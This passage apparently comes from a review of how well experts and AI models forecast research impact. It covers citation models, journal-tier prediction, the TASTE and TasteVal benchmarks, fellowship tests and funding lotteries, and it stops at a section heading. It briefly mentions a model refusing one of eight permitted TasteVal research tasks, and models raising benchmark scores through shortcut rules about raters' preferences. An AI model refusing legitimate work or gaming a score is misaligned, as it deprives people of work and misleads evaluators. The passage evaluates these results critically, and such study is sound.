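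Fine-tuned models were most accurate on Nobel Prizes. They picked the prize-winning paper over another by the same scientist 90% of the time, compared with 75% accuracy for best-paper awards. The models may have memorized which papers won Nobels, because those papers are among the most discussed in science. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is "not purely" one of advance forecasting, but argue that memorization cannot be the main explanation because fine-tuning would then have added little. This argument is weak, since fine-tuning could also teach a model to make better use of memorized information. They also found that citation predictions were about equally accurate for papers from 2001 and 2020, which is somewhat more reassuring because older papers have had longer to become famous.

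*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) uses a stricter design. Li and Jacobson trained a model on nearly three million preprints to forecast citations from the title, abstract and date alone. Each test simulated forecasting from an earlier date, using only the citations that existed by then. For papers from early 2021, the model's ranking correlated at 0.62 with the ranking by citations five years later. The correlation was lower, at 0.47, for a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential papers, perhaps because this measure also depends on the later success of the citing papers.

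Some hindsight may still remain, because the model converts each abstract into numbers using a language model built several years after 2021. Li and Jacobson's second test is less exposed to this problem. It compared their model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, at predicting how 62,555 papers from early 2024 would rank by citations over the next two years. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.58 for their model and 0.34 for GPT-4o. The 5% of papers that their model ranked highest received 37% of all the citations.

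These correlations are much higher than the 0.22 between NeurIPS reviewers' scores and the citations of rejected papers. However, the model ranks papers from all fields together, and a computer science preprint usually collects more citations than one in mathematics. Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust for this, so part of the 0.62 comes from the model recognising a paper's field. They cite an earlier text-based model that reached 0.44 within computational linguistics. That figure is probably closer to what an editor or funder choosing within one field could expect.

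Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Impact*, deliberately added the surface cues that the other two studies left out. Their model combines the text with a map of the paper's references, authors, institutions and journal, and uses only citation counts that existed when the paper came out. They trained it on papers up to 2017, then tested it on other papers from those years and on papers from 2018 to 2020. Its error was 10% smaller than the best rival's on papers from the training years and 7% smaller on the later ones. General-purpose language models with no extra training did worst, which suggests that they could not simply recall the counts. An online demonstration lets users change a paper's authors or journal while keeping its text and see how the forecast changes. This is useful for studying what drives citations, but a funder would not want a proposal's score to rise because of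 an author's name.

Li and Jacobson also tried using their forecasts to choose research ideas. A language model wrote 32 proposals at a time, and their citation model picked the one with the highest predicted impact. A second language model, acting as judge, preferred the picked proposal in 48% of comparisons and one written without any selection in 36%, with the rest tied. But when a general-purpose language model made the selection, the judge preferred its choices in 62% of comparisons and the citation model's in 22%. Nobody has carried out any of these ideas, and the judge and the general-purpose model may have similar biases. The disagreement does show that a proposal can score well on predicted citations and poorly on perceived soundness, the criterion on which the two models' choices differed most.

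### Models trained on journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, chose to predict journal decisions instead of citations because citations arrive late and depend partly on where a paper appears. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, took 30 recent articles from each tier, and reduced each article to a short "pitch" containing its research question and theory but not its methods, results, authors or journal. The task was to name the tier of the journal that had published the article. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

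| | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading models, March 2026 | 31% |
| Individual junior researchers | 32% |
| Individual editors and board members | 36% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 41% |
| Majority of editors and board members | 42% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59% |

The best model was again a small one, trained on about 4,500 other articles labelled by tier. The human majority results exclude pitches with tied votes, which left 89 of the 120 pitches for the 48 editors and board members. In seven other social sciences, the best fine-tuned models scored between 55% and 86%, though there were no human panels to compare them with.

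The fine-tuned models' lead over everyone else in naming a pitch's exact tier exaggerates the difference in judgement. That task requires knowing where each tier begins as well as which pitches are better, and many of the untrained models used the scale poorly. Six of the 11 never placed a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. When asked instead to pick the better of two pitches from different tiers, untrained models were right 74% to 79% of the time and a fine-tuned model was right 84% of the time. Training therefore improved ranking, but by much less than the exact-tier results suggested.

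The editors may have had the same difficulty. Their agreement on the exact tier was close to chance (0.05, where 1 is perfect), but they agreed moderately (0.31) on which pitches were better. They did not do the paired version of the task, so the study does not show that a fine-tuned model ranks pitches better than editors do. Editors also don't normally judge a paper without its methods and results, which must have influenced which journal accepted it.

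Leakage is unlikely to explain the result, because all the articles appeared after June 2025 and the leading models, which were the most likely to have seen them, did badly. Surface cues are harder to rule out. A published article has been through its journal's review, and its wording and choice of theory may still reveal what kind of journal that was. Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would have spotted such cues, but a model that has never seen labelled examples has no way to learn which phrases go with which tier. When they cut the pitches down to a brief statement of the idea, the largest fine-tuned model's accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%, while a smaller one's dropped from 58% to 33%. So the larger model had learned something about the ideas themselves, while the smaller one seems to have relied heavily on how they were presented.

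Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit the journals' preference for incremental work, and they propose using the models to sort submissions rather than to replace reviewers. The models' confidence is useful for sorting because it indicates how likely they are to be right. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they named the right tier 95% of the time on average across the eight fields. The editors were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

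### Reviewers' opinions of proposals

A funder could ask for a more modest prediction than a forecast of impact, such as a warning that a proposal's experiments cannot answer its question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed, without the results, from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. It included only papers that reviewers agreed were clearly sound or clearly unsound, which should make the task easier than real reviewing.

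On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. The gap between the two approval rates went from 18 percentage points to 16, so the stricter instructions made the models reject more proposals on average without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Some models did better than average. GPT-5.4 approved 75% of sound and 35% of unsound proposals under the ordinary instructions, but it rejected everything under the strict ones.

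The conference's reviewers had seen each paper's results, which might have revealed flaws that were invisible in the plan. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, and the models still approved 65% of those the researchers considered unsound. Leakage does not seem to be the cause either. On papers from 2026, models whose training had ended earlier had a false approval rate of 77%, and disguising the names of methods changed the results by only about one point. The models do detect gross errors, but they often miss subtler flaws, which are the ones a funder most needs help with. When Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that did not match the hypothesis into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%.

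On real grant applications, models' scores correlate weakly with reviewers' scores. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested several medium-sized models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' scores correlated with the experts' average scores at 0.22 on average and 0.33 at best, about half as strongly as reviewers' scores correlated with each other. Yusuf found a similar correlation, 0.19, for British research councils. The models' training data also included three decades of later medical research, which the original reviewers did not have. The highest correlation came from giving the models only titles and summaries, so their scores may have reflected the topic more than the plan. This study and Yusuf's both measure agreement with reviewers, not the results of the funded projects.

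### Which of two AI ideas works better

In parts of AI research, an experiment can show within weeks which of two ideas is better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) therefore used experimental results instead of opinions to judge ideas. They collected pairs of methods from conference papers that researchers had tested on the same benchmarks, such as two techniques for getting past a chatbot's safety training. The winner was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. The forecaster had to predict the winner from a description of both methods that left out the results.

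Their system was a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and able to look up earlier papers. It chose the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, it got 64% right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 49%. The system's lead was seven pairs (29 against 22), and with only 45 pairs in the set, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 77%. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

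Wen and colleagues say that leading models without fine-tuning scored around 52%, no better than random guessing. That comparison is misleading because of the scoring rule. They asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. Random guessing would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. If a model chose inconsistently on a fifth of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean that it was right on 65% of the others. These models were unreliable, but they may have predicted better than the score suggests.

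The study guards against leakage and surface cues more carefully than most. At least one idea in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the system could look up only papers from before that date. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not noticeably lower its accuracy, and it did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. The researchers also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as a preference for more specialised methods. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one, so the system uses such cues to some extent but does not depend on them.

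Published papers are still a biased sample, because researchers seldom publish a new method that does worse than the old one. The most relevant test for a funder therefore used unpublished ideas. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each of 35 ideas, about half written by people and the rest by a language model. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat a standard method in 21 of 33 cases (64%). That is well below its 77% on published work, and the margin of error runs from 47% to 78%, so the result could be due to chance. We would also need to know how often the new ideas won, because always predicting the same outcome might have done as well.

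Later work suggests that this ability does not require a large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general-purpose ones at a similar task, again limited to language benchmarks. The researchers hope to use such models to guide AI systems that generate their own research ideas. That would be a harder test of the forecasts than any so far, because a system that searches for high-scoring ideas will also find those that the forecaster overrates. This approach also requires a benchmark that is widely accepted as the measure of success. AI safety research often lacks one, so tests of forecasts in that field, such as TASTE, rely on experts' judgements.

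## Experts and AI models judging AI safety research proposals

AI safety research tries to reduce risks from current and future AI systems. Because its results are often hard to check, research programmes rely on experienced researchers to say which projects look promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often such researchers prefer the same proposals, and whether language models can predict their preferences. Some researchers hope to automate safety research, and an AI system that chose its own projects would need to recognise good ones. The work was part of the Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

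### Proposals and ratings

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote all the proposals in the benchmark. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Fellows Program. They had the model infer a question that might have prompted each one, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test does not cover, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all, each roughly 200 to 250 words long. One selection criterion was similarity to the human-written proposals, so the set leans towards ideas similar to existing work in the field.

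Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. They came from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety research, and Constellation, a research centre. Four of them worked on each question:

1. Each researcher read the three proposals alone and scored them from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). They also said whether their confidence on that question was weak, medium or strong.
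2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair talked through its disagreements.
3. Each researcher gave revised scores, which could still differ from their partner's.

The two pairs did not talk to each other, so each pair's scores provide a check on the other's.

### Agreement before and after discussion

Before discussion, when a researcher in Baig and colleagues' study preferred one of two proposals for the same question, a researcher from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows how agreement varied with the first researcher's confidence.

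| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Grant reviewers do slightly better. Yusuf found a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers of British grant applications. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers would put a random pair of applications in the same order about 58% of the time. The 53% comes from 370 comparisons, so the true figure could be as high as 58%. The automated selection had also already removed the proposals that looked weakest, which probably lowered the 53%.

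Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose to 68% only among researchers who felt strongly confident after talking, and that figure is based on 65 comparisons, with a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. Baig and colleagues argue that the discussions added information, since averaging two partners' original scores produced agreement of only 57%. With so few comparisons, the difference between 57% and 68% could be chance.

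A language model sorted 129 recorded disagreements between researchers by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or clearer writing might have prevented these disagreements. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

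In a separate comparison without discussion or confidence ratings, AI-written proposals won about half of their contests against paraphrased human ones. The raters agreed with each other only about half the time, so they could have produced a tie even if one group was clearly better. Baig and colleagues think the result was mostly noise. They had also entered two AI-written proposals, the best of 40, in a real selection round for the Fellows Program in December 2025 without telling the judges. One came last and the other 37th out of 74.

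### How the human figure reached 77%

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which a single researcher had a clear preference, meaning that the researcher scored them at least two points apart and reported strong confidence on both after discussion. The proposals could answer different questions, which made many more pairs available. These rules left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances reduced the set to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

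The confident researcher's preference is the "correct" answer for each pair of proposals. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. For proposals on different questions, the two scores could come from different people. For example, if the confident researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, and two other researchers gave A a 3 and B a 2, that counts as agreement. Ties do not count either way. On the 85 pairs of proposals they could check, the scores matched the confident researcher's preference 77% of the time.

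Baig and colleagues think this method slightly underestimates agreement, because some people score more generously than others. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The 77% figure may also be too high. The filters are justified mainly by raising agreement in the same ratings that produce the estimate, so some of the gain may be luck. The figure depends on which pairs the cap removed. When Baig and colleagues removed pairs at random instead, it ranged from 70% to 82%. Four proposals still appear ten times each and account for 40 of the 92 pairs. On the other 52 pairs, human agreement was about 70%.

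The 77% figure applies only to pairs on which an expert had a strong opinion. A programme choosing between applicants also has to decide pairs on which nobody is sure, and these researchers agreed on those barely more often than chance.

### Model results and the margin of error

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models and counted how often each picked the proposal the confident researcher preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's verdict without seeing any of that person's earlier ratings. In a second version, each model gave its own judgement. The table shows some of the results.

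| Model | Predicting the researcher | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 62% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 45% |

A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time (the standard deviation is 5.2 percentage points), and every model's score in the main test falls within that range. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. It got about 55 pairs right, and a single guessing model would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but if 19 models all guessed independently, the best would reach 55 about half the time.

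The 19 results average 52%, and their standard deviation of 5.1 points is also almost exactly what guessing would produce, so the ranking of the models means very little. For example, Opus 5 went from 51% to 62% when asked for its own judgement, and Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, matched it.

Even the range of 40% to 60% is too narrow, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent. A model that misjudges one of the four most common proposals can get up to ten pairs wrong as a result. The human figure also has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Experts probably agree with the labels more often than Fable 5 does, but the size of the gap is unclear. The gap shrinks from 17 points to about 8 (70% against 62%) on the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals. Measuring a model's accuracy to within five points would take about 380 independent pairs.

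Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. The nine models released before June 2026 and the ten released in June and July both averaged 52%.

Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. The instructions told models to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but this was still the main reason in 42% of their explanations on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the rest. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. However, that is only about three of the 18 pairs, and Fable 5's accuracy on the other 74 fell from 69% to 61%.

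### Minutes per proposal

Researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models saw little more than the proposal text and the scoring instructions, and many used only hundreds or a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) per answer. People running a programme would normally evaluate proposals more carefully before committing several months of staff time, so these results don't show how well experts or models can do at their best.

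The comparison also favours the humans because they discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models did not. Without that discussion, human agreement was also close to chance. The results suggest that models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, on pairs where one of those researchers was confident.

The comparison could be defended on the grounds that a good reasoning model should benefit more from a larger thinking budget than from a scripted debate. Fable 5's results give this some support, since its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. But no other model improved with effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time, so more thinking doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Nobody has tested whether models would do better with a discussion or a literature search.

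### Agreement and foresight

The benchmark's main limitation is that its correct answers are the opinions of certain researchers. Baig and colleagues report no results from carrying out the projects, so a perfect score would show that a model can reproduce those opinions, but not that it can predict which projects would succeed.

The difference could be large. Suppose that the proposal experts prefer turns out to be better 60% of the time (an invented figure). A model that always agreed with the experts would score 100% on the benchmark but pick the better proposal 60% of the time. A model that agreed with them on 77% of pairs, and disagreed at random on the rest, would pick the better proposal 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4 = 55% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would score 60% on the benchmark, the same as Fable 5.

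Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a perfect score would mostly mean agreeing with two people. On 16 pairs of proposals, most of the scores from the other discussion pair favoured the proposal counted as the wrong answer. Showing Kimi K3 examples of the researchers' past ratings raised its accuracy from 59% to 66%, higher than any model's score in the main test. But Baig and colleagues found that the explanations models gave after seeing such examples contained many simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model can use such rules to raise its score without learning anything about which research works.

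The researchers also seem to prefer more novel proposals. Five models separately rated which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. Their novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, while their importance ratings correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23. The correlation for tractability was negative, so the researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models considered harder to complete. By contrast, the medical researchers in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment gave the most novel proposals lower scores. One of these groups may be better at recognising promising work, or novelty may be worth more in a young field, but preferences alone are not enough to tell which.

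### Tests scored by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research judgement by the results it produces. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, each scored numerically on hidden test data. The person or model being evaluated decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent writes the code, so programming skill should not affect the result. Each attempt has 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

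The main measure is the computing time needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task, and compared models with the best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. With only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused, the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

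Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The recent gains are therefore mainly in how quickly models reach a good result, rather than how good their best result is.

TasteVal and TASTE test different skills, so models can beat experts at choosing experiments in the first and still barely beat chance at choosing proposals in the second. In TasteVal, the problem is already chosen, and the model can try an idea, see the score and change course, so it doesn't have to predict in advance which idea will win. In TASTE, the model has to compare whole projects with no feedback, and its choices are checked against an opinion rather than a result. The pattern is similar in political economy, where *Can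 AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Some safety research has these features, including work on resisting hostile prompts. But there is no hidden test set for scoring a project on whether a future model might deceive its developers, so a high multiplier is weak evidence that a model could choose such projects well.

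*TastyBench*, an early-stage project from 2025, tested whether models could rank AI papers by how fast they gathered citations. It used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, and measured each paper's citations per month over its first 15 months. The models compared the papers two at a time, using a short description of each paper's core idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally poorly, and longer summaries of the methods did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the full introductions and methods sections, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results.

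With 38 papers, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. *TastyBench* also excluded papers with fewer than 20 citations, which narrows the range of citation counts, and had no human forecasts for comparison. The newer models in Zhu and colleagues' study predicted citations better, but on an easier task. *TastyBench* uses citation speed because it favours methods that other researchers can quickly reuse, but describes the measure as flawed. Citation speed suits safety research even less well, since a warning about a distant risk might matter greatly without giving anyone a method to reuse.

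*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but not its concrete approaches. This test is based on later publications instead of opinions, but publications show what researchers chose to work on, not whether the work succeeded.

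### A research-taste test for fellowship applicants

Mentors choosing fellows also have to predict who will do good safety research. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyses the selection of its summer 2026 fellows from about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places. Some mentors tested applicants by asking them to assess a hypothetical research direction. Mentors then ranked the applicants they might accept.

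Among the 393 people who took the test, those with higher scores were more likely to make a mentor's list, with an AUC of 0.63 (margin of error 0.57 to 0.69). A language model had given each application a composite score for research, technical and soft skills, which did about as well, with an AUC of 0.62. MATS also sorted the test results into grades.

| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
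|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 12% |

The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so each contains information that the other lacks, although MATS concludes that the test adds no dramatic value beyond the composite. If both scores follow bell curves and are independent within both the ranked and unranked groups, combining them would raise the AUC to about 0.68. That gain would be useful to a programme with so many applicants, but it is far from enough to decide individual cases.

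MATS also warns that the AUC is probably too high because the people who took the test had stronger applications on average than those who didn't, though range restriction of this kind would usually make it too low. A more serious problem is that mentors seem to have known the scores, since MATS says mentors disregarded the high scores of applicants it had flagged for misusing AI tools. If mentors used the scores to make their lists, the test influenced the outcome it was supposed to predict.

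A mentor's ranking is also another expert opinion. MATS could compare both the rankings and the test scores with its fellows' later research to see which predicts it better. But it would have results only for the roughly one in 18 applicants who got a place, unless it also followed those it rejected.

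## What the predictors have in common and what they are worth to a funder

The forecasts described so far concern different outcomes and use different measures of success, so their raw scores are not directly comparable. The table lists them roughly in the order they become available, starting with those a funder could use before any work begins. A "simple rule" is any easy alternative to the forecast, such as a p-value cut-off or a citation count.

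| Forecast | Available | Outcome | Sample | Result | Beats chance? | Beats a simple rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH percentile scores | Before the project | Citations | Li and Agha's 137,215 funded grants | Correlation of 0.09 | Yes, slightly | Adds to the applicant's record |
| Language models on AI safety proposals | Before the project | An expert's preference | 92 pairs in TASTE | Best model 60% right | Not clearly | Not tested |
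| Fine-tuned model on unpublished AI ideas | Before the experiment | Whether the idea beats a standard method | Wen and colleagues' 33 ideas | 64% right | Not clearly | Unknown |
| h-index formula | 5 to 12 years into a career | h-index five years later | Acuna and colleagues' 3,293 scientists | 67% of variance | Yes | Yes, but partly by counting old papers |
| Early-career output | Early in a career | Top-tenth output in mid-career | Kwiek and Szymula's 320,564 scientists | 52% came from the early top tenth | Yes | It is a simple rule |
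| Conference reviewers' scores | Finished paper | Citations after seven years | Cortes and Lawrence's 414 accepted and 680 rejected papers | Correlation of 0.05 (accepted) and 0.22 (rejected) | Only for rejected papers | Not tested |
| Text-based citation model | Finished paper | Citation rank after two years | Li and Jacobson's 62,555 preprints | Correlation of 0.58 | Yes | Unclear, as it partly recognises the field |
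| Replication markets | Published result | Replication | Gordon and colleagues' 103 findings | 73% right, correlation of 0.58 | Yes | No, a p-value rule gets 72% |
| Automated replication forecasts | Published result | Replication | 41 claims in the last round of the public challenge | 8 of 15 teams had a Brier score below 0.25 | Some teams, narrowly | No sign of it |
| Extrapolated citations | Five years after publication | Citations at 30 years | Wang, Song and Barabási's 4,492 physics papers | 93.5% within two standard deviations | Yes | Disputed |
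| Breakthrough signals | Once a topic is growing | A breakthrough | Davis and colleagues' 18 flagged topics | 17 succeeded | Yes | Not tested |

Most of these forecasts beat chance, but very few clearly beat a cheap alternative, and several studies never tried one.

### Patterns across the forecasts

Forecasters are usually better at spotting poor work than at ranking good work. Conference scores predicted citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, and low prices in replication markets were far more reliable than high ones. Range restriction accounts for some of this. Li and Agha found an exception in NIH scores, which were most informative among the best applications. A funder therefore can't assume that differences between its top scores are pure noise.

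Forecasts also improve as results come in, if those results bear directly on the outcome. P-values are good predictors of replication, and early citations are good predictors of later ones. A finished paper on its own helps less than one might expect, judging by the conference reviewers' scores.

Pooled judgements usually predict better than single ones. Wang cites a study of 1,561 reviews of 280 grant applications in which the average review predicted the funding board's decision with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a single review. Using more than four reviewers did not materially improve the prediction. The study looked at funding decisions rather than project results, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer for results. Suppose that two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, as Yusuf found, and that one reviewer's score correlates with later citations at 0.06. The average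 score would then correlate with citations at 0.09 for four reviewers, 0.11 for twelve, and 0.12 for an unlimited number.

Predictions become less accurate as cases differ more from those with known outcomes. Wen and colleagues' system was 77% accurate on published ideas and 64% accurate on unpublished ones. Automated replication forecasts were most accurate when teams had trained their systems on results from the same programme, and less accurate on claims from another. Forecasters predicting whether established theories would hold in new settings were right half the time.

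### Choosing 20 proposals out of 100

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, a score for each, and money for 20 equal grants. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Compared with picking 20 at random, the expected gain per grant is

gain = r × 1.40 × s

where r is the correlation between score and outcome and s is the standard deviation of the outcomes. Perfect foresight would gain 1.40 standard deviations, so r is also the share of the possible gain that the funder captures.

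| Correlation | Source of the figure | Gain in standard deviations | How many of the 20 best projects get funded | Gain in average citations if outcomes are skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random choice | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | NIH scores | 0.13 | 4.7 | 17% |
| 0.3 | Rough estimate for all submissions to a conference | 0.42 | 6.6 | 61% |
| 0.58 | Replication markets | 0.81 | 9.7 | 128% |

The third and fourth columns assume that outcomes follow a bell curve too, and that r holds for all 100 proposals. The second assumption fails for the NIH figure, which comes only from funded grants. If the standard correction for a funded top fifth applied, r would rise from 0.09 to about 0.19 and the gain would be 0.27. The 0.58, included for scale, is for forecasts of replication, and no study has found reviewers predicting the impact of proposals nearly that well.

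Citations are heavily skewed. In Li and Agha's data the standard deviation (574 citations) is about twice the mean (291), so a gain that looks tiny in standard deviations is sizeable relative to the average. The last column assumes that the logarithms of citations follow a bell curve matched to that mean and standard deviation, and that r is the correlation with the logarithms. Under these assumptions, even a correlation of 0.09 brings 17% more citations, or about 50 per grant.

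But much of that gain comes from a few highly cited grants. By chance alone, the average of 20 such grants typically varies by about 128 citations (574/√20), more than twice the gain. In any one round, a funder who follows the scores will therefore often do worse than one who picks at random. The advantage shows up only over hundreds of grants.

### The case for a partial lottery

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that NIH stop ranking its best applications. Reviewers would pick out the meritorious applications, and a computer would choose among them at random. If NIH could fund 10% of applications, the pool might be the top 20% to 30%. Applications that were not drawn would go into the next draw four months later, and each scientist could enter only one application at a time.

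They accept that experts can screen out infeasible or badly conceived proposals, but not that experts can rank the rest. They list ten advantages of a draw, including cheaper administration and less disappointment for unsuccessful applicants. They say the main one is fairness, because a draw cannot favour men, famous applicants or established fields. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, again call bias perhaps the best argument for a lottery. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) restates the case, arguing that luck has always played a part in choosing among proposals above a quality threshold and that a draw saves time.

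Fang and Casadevall also compare a lottery to an index fund, which buys the whole stock market and beats most professional investors. The comparison is weak. Index funds do well because trading makes share prices reflect much of what investors know, and proposals have no such prices.

The selection formula gives a better test. The table applies it to the same 100 proposals and 20 grants, assuming scores are equally informative throughout their range.

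| Rule | Share of the gain from ranking | Gain if r = 0.09 | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20 | 100% | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Fund the top 10, draw 10 from the next 20 | 93% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Draw 20 from the top 40 | 69% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Draw 20 from the top 60 | 46% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Draw 20 from all 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In Fang and Casadevall's example, a lottery that funds a tenth of all applications from a pool of 20% to 30% of them would keep between two thirds and four fifths of the gain. If they are right that scores within the pool are noise, the lottery loses none of the gain, but if Li and Agha are right that scores are most informative at the very top, it loses more than the table suggests.

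In the nearest thing to a direct test of ranking against a lottery, Wang simulated extra places for rejected machine-learning papers. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores beat a random draw by 6.6 to 10.7 citation percentile points, and the advantage was largest when there were fewest places. But Wang drew from all rejected papers, whereas funders draw only from proposals that have passed a threshold, so the test probably overstates how much citation impact a funder would lose by using a lottery.

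*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also objects that, in a draw from a wide pool, a proposal can lose to one that is clearly weaker. The second rule in the table largely avoids this by drawing only among proposals near the cut-off, as a reanalysis of Swiss grant scores recommended, according to Wang. The RoRI study of narrow winners and losers also suggests a draw among applicants near the cut-off, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Help 'near miss' researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025).

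The band of applications decided by lottery may have to be wide. In the Australian simulation of different reviewers, only 9% of the 2,705 applications won funding every time, although the agency had funded 23%. Even so, funding the clear winners and choosing among the rest by lottery gives up very little, and it seems better than a lottery for everyone above a threshold.

Other objections concern how people would respond. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, an opinion article, argues that applicants would develop their ideas less thoroughly under a lottery, and that governments are unlikely to allocate their money by chance. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* treats shorter preparation as a potential benefit because it saves applicants time. Which view is right depends on whether the extra preparation improves the research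 or only the proposal, which nobody seems to have measured. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* adds that gaps in funding could hurt large research groups more than small ones.

Lotteries have also faced political opposition. In *Funding by Lottery*, a letter supporting the idea, Barnett (2016) reported that a former head of Australia's main medical research funder had dismissed lotteries in a speech. At the time, only New Zealand's Health Research Council used a lottery, but several European funders have since followed.

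### What funders' trials have found

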